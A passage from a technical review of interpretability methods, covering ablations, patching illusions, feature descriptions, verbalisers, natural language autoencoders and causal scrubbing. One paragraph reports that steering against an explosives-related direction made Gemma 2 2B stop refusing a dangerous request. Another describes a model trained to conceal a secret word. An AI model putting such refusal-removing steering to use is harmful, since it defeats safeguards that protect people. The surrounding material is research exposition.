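*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent repair after an ablation often reflects opposition between components that was already there. Suppose one head adds 3 to a word's score and a later head always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 2, because the later head stops subtracting 1. This can look as if the later head repaired a third of the damage, even though there is no hidden backup. Whatever the mechanism, the drop in the score understates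 what the removed head itself contributes.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) measures which parts are responsible. It uses a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small, in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name Mary. If a later part $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the model's preference for the right name before the ablation and $y_c$ afterwards, its share of the repair is

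$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all later parts.

A second ablation can reveal a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes one set of components and then looks for others whose removal now matters more. For the duplicate *court* unit, switching off its partner normally changes nothing, but once the unit is off, switching off the partner makes *house* and *yard* less likely. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for the size of the change in an image model by replacing the ablation with equally large changes unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, so it was not a general reaction to disturbance.

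Duplication among SAE features may also come from the SAE itself. One SAE may use a single feature to represent what another represents with several. To allow for this, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether a combination of up to eight features in the second SAE can reproduce the ablation of one feature in the first.

Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only emotional word from each of 100 film-review sentences, and GPT-2 Small's preference between *wonderful* and *awful* moved in the expected direction for 77 of them. But SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, was hardly better than chance at identifying the features whose activations had changed (0.52, where chance is 0.5). When they added an emotional clause instead, SHAP scored 0.79. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, and they warn that some feature may still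 carry the information when an ablation has no effect.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

An interchange intervention can also succeed by a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions that change a layer's activity along only one direction $v$ of length 1. With a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the new activity is

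$$h' = h_b + (v^{\top}h_s - v^{\top}h_b)\,v$$

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. Unit 1 is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is zero. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it were nonzero. Only unit 3 carries the number to the output.

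Suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of units 1 and 2, from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$. The hidden activity becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the source's output even though the patch leaves unit 3 unchanged. The difference in unit 1, the disconnected unit, determines the size of the change along $v$, and that change activates unit 2, the dormant unit.

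Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. By optimising for the desired change in the output, they found two directions that seemed to encode which name comes first. One was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the other was in the residual stream. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, as a share of the original preference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

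| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by optimisation | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All of the activity there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer did not help. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Directions like the one in the MLP layer are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the layer random weights.

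Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are facts about how the model represents information, not illusions. They point out that even unit 3 in the small example fails the test, because patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5 if one removes the disconnected part of its direction.

That result depends on using the remaining vector at its reduced length. When we rescale this vector and the remainder of the misleading direction to length 1, both give 5. We cannot distinguish the two using a network with a single output number, so the comparisons in GPT-2 are better evidence.

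Wu and colleagues also question those comparisons in their reply. They count the MLP direction as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% on the measure in the table without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components normally share this job, so one that shifts half of the preference is still important.

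They also concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch might change only one of them. They think this is less likely, partly because random weights give the same result.

This problem is less likely when testing a single neuron, because the test changes only that neuron's activation and acts through that neuron's own weights. SAE features are directions that mix many neurons, but SAE training does not reward an effect on the output in the way this optimisation does. Some of the risk returns if researchers try thousands of features and keep the one with the desired effect. Patching the whole layer and removing the disconnected part are useful controls in either case.

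### Activity the model never produces

Many interventions, including the one that activates the dormant pathway, create activity that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activity for some class of inputs fills a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of one point on the edge with the vertical position of another can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. They measured this divergence for three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, and cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

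The divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but otherwise it can make a wrong explanation look confirmed. In one small network, a hidden unit stays at zero for every natural input of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a particular class B input activates only this unit, and the network then answers A. The experiment seems to show how the network recognises class A, but no natural class A input uses that unit.

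Researchers can detect such cases by checking whether an intervention activates units that are silent on natural inputs of the target class. They can also move the edited activity back into the range of natural examples, which removes the effect in this network. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the intervention in other contexts, because a change that seems harmless in one may alter the output in another.

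### The SAE's own error

If researchers replace a layer's activity with an SAE's reconstruction while they edit a feature, the reconstruction error also changes the output. Let $x$ be the normal activity, $\hat x$ the reconstruction and $\hat x'$ the reconstruction after the edit, and let $F$ be the output measure. Then

$$F(\hat x') - F(x) = \big[F(\hat x') - F(\hat x)\big] + \big[F(\hat x) - F(x)\big]$$

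The first bracket is the effect of the edit, and the second is the effect of the error. If the error lowers a score by 0.30 and removing the feature lowers it by another 0.05, comparing the result with the normal model gives a drop of 0.35, seven times the feature's real effect. A feature with no effect would appear to have an effect of 0.30.

Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid this by comparing each edited run with one in which the activity passes through the SAE unedited. The general intervention formula from Lamsiyah and colleagues instead adds only the change in the features to the original activity, so the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.

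Each choice has a drawback. If researchers use the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, they measure the feature's effect in a model that the SAE has already altered. If they keep the unreconstructed part, it may contain some of the same information as the feature, in which case ablating the feature will understate how much that information matters to the model.

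## Descriptions written from interventions: do they fix the problem?

Most explainers receive only text on which a unit is active, so their evidence doesn't show what effects the unit has. Researchers have since tried giving explainers evidence about effects, letting them run their own experiments, and training models to describe a network's internal activity directly.

### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

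Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example of how the text that activates a feature can fail to show its effect on the model's output. One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but turning it up made the model write about war. Neither finding is enough on its own to describe the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes the word *war* in business and social contexts, as in *trade war*, *bidding war* and *culture war*.

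They proposed two low-compute ways to collect evidence about a feature's effects. The first, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's direction. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

VocabProj is not an intervention, because nobody changes the feature and runs the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves call it "correlative".

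Their second method, TokenChange, does intervene. They ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature held at a fixed value. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in its score $\ell_t$ over all $N = 1{,}024$ positions:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_t^{\text{steered}}(i) - \ell_t^{\text{normal}}(i)\big)$$

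The explainer then receives the 20 tokens at each end of the list. By the paper's estimate, describing all of Gemma 2 2B's MLP features this way takes about 400 times less compute than searching 25,000 passages for top-activating examples.

### Matching descriptions to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the trigger test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five.

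For the effect test, the researchers held the feature at four values, two positive and two negative, while the model continued three openings, such as "I think". This produced 12 texts. They set the strengths using the KL divergence, as Paulo and colleagues had done. They then produced two more sets of 12 texts by steering with two random features. GPT-4o mini read the description and all three sets, then picked the set it judged to be the match. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

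The first number in each cell is the percentage of descriptions that passed the trigger test, and the second is the percentage that passed the effect test. The 95% margins of error are about 1 to 3 percentage points.

| Features | Top-activating examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream SAE | 57 / 49 | 50 / 57 | 45 / 55 | 67 / 65 |
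| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50 / 35 | 21 / 37 | 22 / 40 | 56 / 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAE | 30 / 72 | 18 / 64 | 21 / 72 | 36 / 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56 / 50 | 20 / 48 | 25 / 53 | 63 / 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86 / 37 | 71 / 46 | 74 / 44 | 86 / 42 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream SAE | 44 / 44 | 24 / 43 | 25 / 43 | 60 / 47 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 40 / 34 | 6 / 38 | 6 / 37 | 50 / 37 |

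Descriptions written from top-activating examples did no better than chance on the effect test for MLP features in Gemma and GPT-2, and only slightly better than chance for Llama's neurons. A description written only from activating text can therefore pass the trigger test while giving a judge almost no help in recognising the effect.

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own figures, VocabProj did clearly worse than top-activating examples on the effect test for Llama's residual stream features, and neither VocabProj nor TokenChange did better than those examples for GPT-2's. TokenChange never gained more than 7 points. These results contradict their claim that both methods beat top-activating examples for every model and feature type.

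Combining the evidence worked better, particularly in Gemma, where the pass rate on the effect test rose by 14 to 16 points. Joining the three finished descriptions scored slightly higher still on most effect tests (up to 75%), but lower on the trigger test.

The remaining failures are still considerable. Suppose the judge guesses whenever a description is no help. If a share $k$ of descriptions do help, the pass rate is

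$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{3p - 1}{2}$$

For Gemma's residual stream features, $k$ rises from 24% with top examples to 47% with all three kinds of evidence. For Llama's neurons it rises from 5% to 13%.

The trigger scores are harder to compare across rows. An SAE feature that is inactive on all ten sentences produces a tie, which counts as a failure, so a bad description can easily score below 50%. A Llama neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so even a random description would pass about half the time. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 86% for neurons and 30% for SAE features from the same model family.

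The effect test is also fairly lenient. The two rival sets of texts come from random features, which usually concern something else, so *sport* might be enough to identify a feature that promotes only tennis. The test also ignores the direction of the effect, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses.

Another weakness of TokenChange is that it averages over random passages, in which a phrase like *trade war* is seldom about to occur. If a feature promotes *war* only after words such as *trade*, the average dilutes the effect and gives the explainer no information about when it occurs. Both methods also describe effects as lists of tokens, which suits a feature that promotes *war* but not one that tracks position in a sentence.

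### How often the two kinds of description agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions from top examples and from VocabProj by hand, for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation | Share | Example from activating text | Example from promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
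| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Promoted tokens more abstract | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Unrelated | 13% | Notable locations, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The comparison covers only descriptions that had already passed both tests. This leaves out the worst failures, so the share of ordinary descriptions that mislead readers about effects may be higher than 13%. The categories also depend on judgement, since it is not obvious that birdwatching is more abstract than wildlife.

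Six graduate students rated descriptions of another 100 features and mostly confirmed the pattern. They preferred descriptions from top examples for explaining what activates a feature, and combined descriptions for explaining both what activates it and what effects it has. VocabProj did slightly worse on effects than expected from the automated test.

Evidence about a feature's effects can sometimes also show what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features with no known activating text and built about 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it promoted and from descriptions of those tokens. Of the residual stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. Sentences written by a language model succeeded in only 12%, so the promoted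 tokens were more useful here than the descriptions.

### A blank image with one feature switched on

In vision, the rest of the model can describe an intervention itself. A vision-language model consists of an image encoder and a language model that answers questions about what the encoder passes on. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave such models a plain white image $\tilde I$ and added one SAE feature's decoder direction $d_i$ at every position in the encoder:

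$$h(\tilde I) \leftarrow h(\tilde I) + \alpha\, d_i$$

They then asked the language model what it saw. The strength $\alpha$ was the one that worked best on 500 other features.

The four scores measure whether the resulting description fits the feature's activations. Two use real images that strongly activate the feature. One of these measures how much the active region overlaps the region that matches the description, and the other measures how similar the active region is to the description. The remaining two use images generated from the description. One measures how strongly these images activate the feature, and the other measures how often they activate it more than a random photograph does.

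| Encoder | Evidence for the description | Overlap | Similarity | Activation on generated images | Beats a random photograph (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Steered blank image | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 | Top five images, with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 | Top five images plus steering | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3 | Steered blank image | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.655 |
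| InternVL3 | Top five images, with heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.775 |
| InternVL3 | Top five images plus steering | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 0.833 |

Descriptions from steering alone did worse on both scores that use generated images. Steering with random directions of the same length did much worse still, so the descriptions depend on the feature. The steering descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Combining steering with the top images gave the best results on generated images.

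A blank image has an advantage over photographs because it contains no distracting context. The explainer described one feature's top images as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering the feature on a blank image produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Photographs of such branches often include birds, just as legal passages often contain *court*.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In 125 cases for each encoder, the explainer with heatmaps described an animal where the steering method described the background. Because the features were selected for their large score differences, the count shows that the error happens but not how common it is.

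All four scores test whether the description matches what activates the feature, even though the description was written from the feature's effect. Nobody checked whether it predicts what the feature does when the model processes a real photograph. Adding a feature to a blank image may also create a state that the encoder never produces naturally, with the risks that such states carry.

### Contributions to the output on ordinary images

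Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, avoid that problem by estimating effects on ordinary images. Their method, CODEC, assigns each neuron a contribution to the score $y$ of the network's top class. In the simplest version, the contribution of neuron $j$ is its activation $h_j$ multiplied by the gradient:

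$$c_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

If a strongly active neuron lowers the score, its contribution is negative, which a list of its top-activating images would not show. In their main experiments, Melander and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps from a baseline to the actual input. The contributions then add up to the change in the output.

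Averaging gradients along a path helps with duplicate units. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a + b)$ and units $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1. But if both rise together from 0 to 1, each has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 after that, so each gets a contribution of 0.5.

Melander and colleagues recorded these contributions in ResNet-50 on 50,000 images and trained an SAE on them instead of on activations. Each *mode* it learned is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the class *black widow*, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes built from activations.

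CODEC does not produce written descriptions, so someone would still have to put the modes into words. It also links a mode to a class such as *black widow* by correlation over images, although the ablations then test that link. Because the standard version considers only the top class, it can miss a neuron's effects on other classes.

### Explainers that run their own experiments

Another approach lets the explainer collect its own evidence. MAIA (2024), an early agent of this kind from some of the researchers behind the FIND benchmark, generates and edits images to find out what a neuron in an image network responds to (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*). Editing an image can separate a bird from its branch, which a fixed set of photographs may not do. Agents that could run experiments also wrote Goodfire's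 neuron descriptions for Qwen.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, a similar system for language models. It starts with a description from top-activating examples, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all. It then scores the description on seven measures, finds the weakest score, and proposes a revised description.

The original description of one Gemma 2 feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised descriptions all added that the text is informal French, which turned out to be the main trigger. For another feature, code and equations ranked first and medical research second, but no description was clearly best. The agent reported that this feature seemed to have several meanings.

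Overall, a revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each original competed against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time, so the Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would give. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than the revision from any single round.

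These win rates do not show that the revisions made descriptions better on average. Comparing the original description directly with the final revision would be more informative. The French example shows that the procedure can find a trigger that the first description missed.

The measures have problems too. One uses a language model to judge whether randomly highlighted tokens in an activating text caused the activation. The score rises when the answer is yes, although the answer should usually be no for an accurate description of a specific trigger.

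None of the seven measures concerns the feature's effect. InterpAgent can steer a feature if a user asks, but by default the result does not affect the ranking. In one demonstration, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used the agent to find a direction related to explosives in Gemma 2 2B and steered strongly against it. The model stopped refusing a dangerous request but still refused an unrelated one and answered a harmless question normally. This is evidence of a specific effect, but it comes from single examples. Even well-chosen experiments on inputs alone would not have revealed the effect.

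### Models that put internal activity into words

The methods so far describe one unit across many inputs. A *verbaliser* is a language model that receives another model's whole activity vector at one or more positions and describes it or answers questions about it. It could in principle report what the other model has computed, but it could also infer the input text and answer from that.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared two verbalisers with the same language model given only the original text and the question, not the internal activity.

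| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, a verbaliser trained on questions about activity | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which needs no training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalisers could have answered from the text alone. To show that the activity vectors contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the question sets.

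They then fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, which contained facts the verbaliser did not know. When a person's name gave a clue to the answer, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped. When the names and facts were completely made up, both verbalisers scored zero on all six kinds of question.

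When the target model had learned shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Its answers seem to have been guesses based on the names. In a reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned the made-up facts, so the target model could not have supplied the answers. LIT still gave the right answer 12–45% of the time.

The zero scores are less conclusive, because even a perfect verbaliser would have done badly if the activity vectors it received barely contained the information. Li and colleagues showed that the target model had learned the facts, but not that they were easy to find in those vectors. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple probe was right only 18–38% of the time.

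There is also evidence that some verbalisers report information that is not in the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks. They tested one on a model that they had fine-tuned to make users guess a secret word, such as *tree*, without saying it. The verbaliser identified both the game and the word. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats such secrets as the critical case, because a verbaliser can outperform someone reading the conversation only if the conversation doesn't contain the information. Any clues to the word in the conversation would make the test less convincing.

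Newer versions still have this difficulty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists reconstruction of the surrounding text as a reason these models are hard to evaluate.

### Text that can rebuild the activity

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a verbaliser at Anthropic that learns without questions and answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The first turns an activity vector $h$ into a short text $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the text. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, measured as the share of variance explained:

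$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h(z)$ is the rebuilt vector and $\bar h$ the average vector. The NLAs reached values of 0.6 to 0.8.

The texts have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared in the NLA's texts. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

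But the texts also contain false claims. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study, cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were accurate, but only 28% of claims about particular entities and 24% about details.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies the activity vector. The two parts of a natural language autoencoder could share a code in which false statements reliably stand for particular vectors.

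*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes close to this. Before its main training, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) normally learns from summaries written by Claude. The researchers instead asked Claude for false statements and trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on those. One false statement was that a Latin American textile craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages.

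| First training texts | Share of variance explained | Accurate claims before main training | Accurate claims after main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed the activity almost as well, even though over 99% of its claims were false. This is partly because even the false texts usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word still reached 0.67.

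Training does remove some kinds of irrelevant text. When Claude ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the NLA dropped the sentence within the first 12% of the main training. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping identify a vector, but a false statement can help if it varies with the input. The experiment used a small model and relatively little training data, and even its ordinary NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's.

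Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, likewise found that standard training makes the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. A modified objective, which models the whole range of vectors compatible with a text, kept this improvement and limited the increase in unsupported details.

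Even an accurate description may describe only the input. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks individual claims against the activity vector, but explicitly does not address whether they describe the model's later computation, since testing that requires an intervention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so with a rhyming couplet. Opus 4.6 received a first line ending in "grab it" and normally finished the second with *rabbit*. At the line break, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, along with related words, and rebuilt vectors from both versions. They then added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's activity at the line break:

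$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, *mouse* and *house* became the most common endings, but it succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

The result shows that a change at the line break can alter a word several words later. It is weaker evidence that the original text correctly described a plan to write *rabbit*, because a push towards *mouse* might change the rhyme even if the model had not yet selected one. A more direct test would be to remove the rabbit direction without adding a mouse direction, and check whether *rabbit* becomes less likely.

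## Which experiments separate a correlational description from a causal one

No single experiment tests everything a description might claim about a unit's trigger, its effect and its role as a mediator, so a researcher has to decide which claim the description makes before choosing a test. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a description is only a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and that researchers have often confused hypotheses with validated descriptions.

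| Claim | Experiment | Control | Result that would refute it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Edit only the named property and record the activation | Edits of similar size that leave the property alone | The activation stays the same, or follows something else | Other triggers; any effect on the output |
| Effect | Remove the unit, and force it up at several strengths | Random directions of matched size; the SAE's unedited reconstruction | The named output changes no more than in the controls | Effects on other prompts and other outputs |
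| Mediator | Exchange activations between inputs that differ in the property | Exchanges between inputs that share the property | The output does not move towards that of the other input, even when likely duplicates are exchanged too | Other routes by which the property affects the output |

A unit can pass the tests for trigger and effect and still not be a mediator. Suppose its activation rises from 0 to 1 when *court* appears, but later layers respond only to activations above 3. Editing the text changes the unit's activation, and strong steering changes the output, but the word does not affect the output through this unit. An exchange would reveal this because it uses only activations the unit has on real inputs.

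### The "court" unit from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. An SAE feature is described as *legal text*, but a researcher suspects that it actually activates on the word *court* and makes *house* and *yard* more likely.

To test what activates the unit, the researcher takes 100 legal passages and 100 non-legal ones and writes two versions of each, one with *court* and one with a substitute such as *tribunal* or *stadium*. The table shows the share of passages on which the unit is active.

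| | With *court* | With a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 98% | 3% |
| Not legal | 96% | 1% |

If *legal text* were the trigger, both figures in the top row would be high. If the unit responded to *court* only in its legal sense, only the top left figure would be high. Instead, the word changes the share by an average of 95 percentage points, and the legal content changes it by 2. Changing an unrelated word, such as *Monday* to *Tuesday*, almost never affects the unit. The trigger could still be the letters *court* rather than the word, which the researcher can check with *courteous* and *courtship*.

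The remaining steps concern the output, measured as the total probability that the next word is *house* or *yard*. The unit may raise this probability by itself, later layers may not use it, or it may have a duplicate.

| Step | If it promotes them alone | If it is idle | If it has a duplicate | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the unit after *court* (0.100 before) | Large fall | No change | No change | 0.098 |
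| Force it on in text without *court* (0.002 before) | Rise | No change | Rise | 0.060 |
| Give it, on a *tribunal* passage, its activation from a *court* passage (0.002 before) | Rise | No change | Rise | 0.061 |
| Remove it together with a likely duplicate (0.097 without the duplicate alone) | Large fall | No further fall | Large fall | 0.031 |

The first row uses the SAE's unedited reconstruction as its baseline because reconstruction error alone lowers the probability from 0.120 to 0.100. The further drop to 0.098 is too small for the unit to be the only one promoting these words, but the unit could either be idle or have its effect duplicated by other units.

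Steering separates a correlational description from a causal one. The researcher sets the unit to several multiples of its usual activation and repeats each run with ten random directions of the same size.

| Strength | *house* and *yard*, unit | *house* and *yard*, random directions | Legal words, unit | Intact answers, unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 99% |
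| 1 | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 38% |

The researcher can reject the idea that the unit is idle, because an idle unit would have no more effect than the random directions. The legal words test whether *legal text* describes the effect. They stay level until strength 5, where most of the text is broken and the random directions raise them about as much (to 0.038). Someone who had tested only strength 5, without the random directions, would have concluded that the unit makes the model write about law.

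In the exchange, the *tribunal* passage moves 60% of the way to the probability that follows *court*:

$$\frac{0.061 - 0.002}{0.100 - 0.002} \approx 0.60$$

The opposite exchange sets the unit's activation to zero on the *court* passage, which only repeats the ablation. As a control, the researcher exchanges activations between a judgment and a tennis report that both contain *court*. If the unit carried legal content, this exchange should change the probability of legal words, but that probability stays the same.

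To find a duplicate, the researcher looks for units that are active on the same passages and promote the same words. Removing the best candidate alone lowers the probability by 0.003, and removing the original unit alone lowers it by 0.002. Removing both lowers it by 0.069, far more than the sum of the separate drops. Removing the original and an unrelated unit of similar size leaves the probability at 0.096, so removing just any two units does not cause the large drop.

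The evidence now supports a longer description: *active on the word "court"; makes "house" and "yard" more likely, as does at least one other unit*. Even with both units removed, the probability is 0.031, well above the 0.002 in text without *court*, so something else in the model must also contribute.

### Causal scrubbing

The steps so far test one unit at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole account of how a model produces some behaviour. The researcher draws a diagram of the supposed computation and matches each step to a part of the model. The diagram implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a part only records whether a number is greater than 3, its activation on an input with 5 should work equally well on an input with 8. Parts the diagram leaves out should not matter, so their activations can come from any input.

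Scrubbing makes all these replacements at once. It starts at the output and works back to the input, each time choosing at random among the inputs that the diagram treats as equivalent. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood Research express the result as a share of the normal performance:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

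Here $L$ is the loss, and "shuffled" means that the correct answers are assigned to the wrong inputs. Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this keeps activations in their usual range and removes only their connection with the current input.

One test of the method used a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. Two versions of the account recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and a more specific version that combined them recovered 72%. Another test used a small model whose attention heads continue a repeated sequence. A simple account of how they do this recovered only 35%, and a revised one with more pathways recovered 86%.

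A false hypothesis can still pass. Suppose the diagram says that the *court* unit records whether a passage is legal. On each legal passage, scrubbing gives the unit its activation from a random legal passage, and it treats the other passages in the same way. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 passages, 90 of the 100 legal passages and 10 of the 900 others contain *court*. The expected number of passages on which the activation changes is

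$$100 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \;+\; 900 \times 2 \times \frac{10}{900} \times \frac{890}{900} \approx 38$$

Replacements drawn from the whole corpus would change it on 180. If every change does the same damage, the false hypothesis recovers $1 - 38/180 \approx 79\%$ of what the unit contributes. This is the square of the 0.89 correlation that *legal text* scored on the same corpus, so scrubbing gives no new evidence about the trigger. Redwood Research acknowledge that the method cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data, and that it penalizes a false hypothesis too little when they usually do. Adding passages about tennis courts would help here, as it does with correlational scores.

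Every hypothesis about an idle unit passes, because no replacement worsens the model's predictions. The same can happen with a duplicated unit if the hypothesis leaves the duplicate untouched. A wrong hypothesis can also pass if the replacements improve predictions on half of the inputs and worsen them equally on the rest, since the average loss does not change. Researchers can detect this by comparing the scrubbed and normal outputs on each input.

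It is also unclear how high a score should be. One of the developers later said of these results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes a more formal approach, applying statistical tests to six circuits from the literature. The tests check whether each proposed circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it and whether the circuit is minimal.

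### Predictions and fresh data

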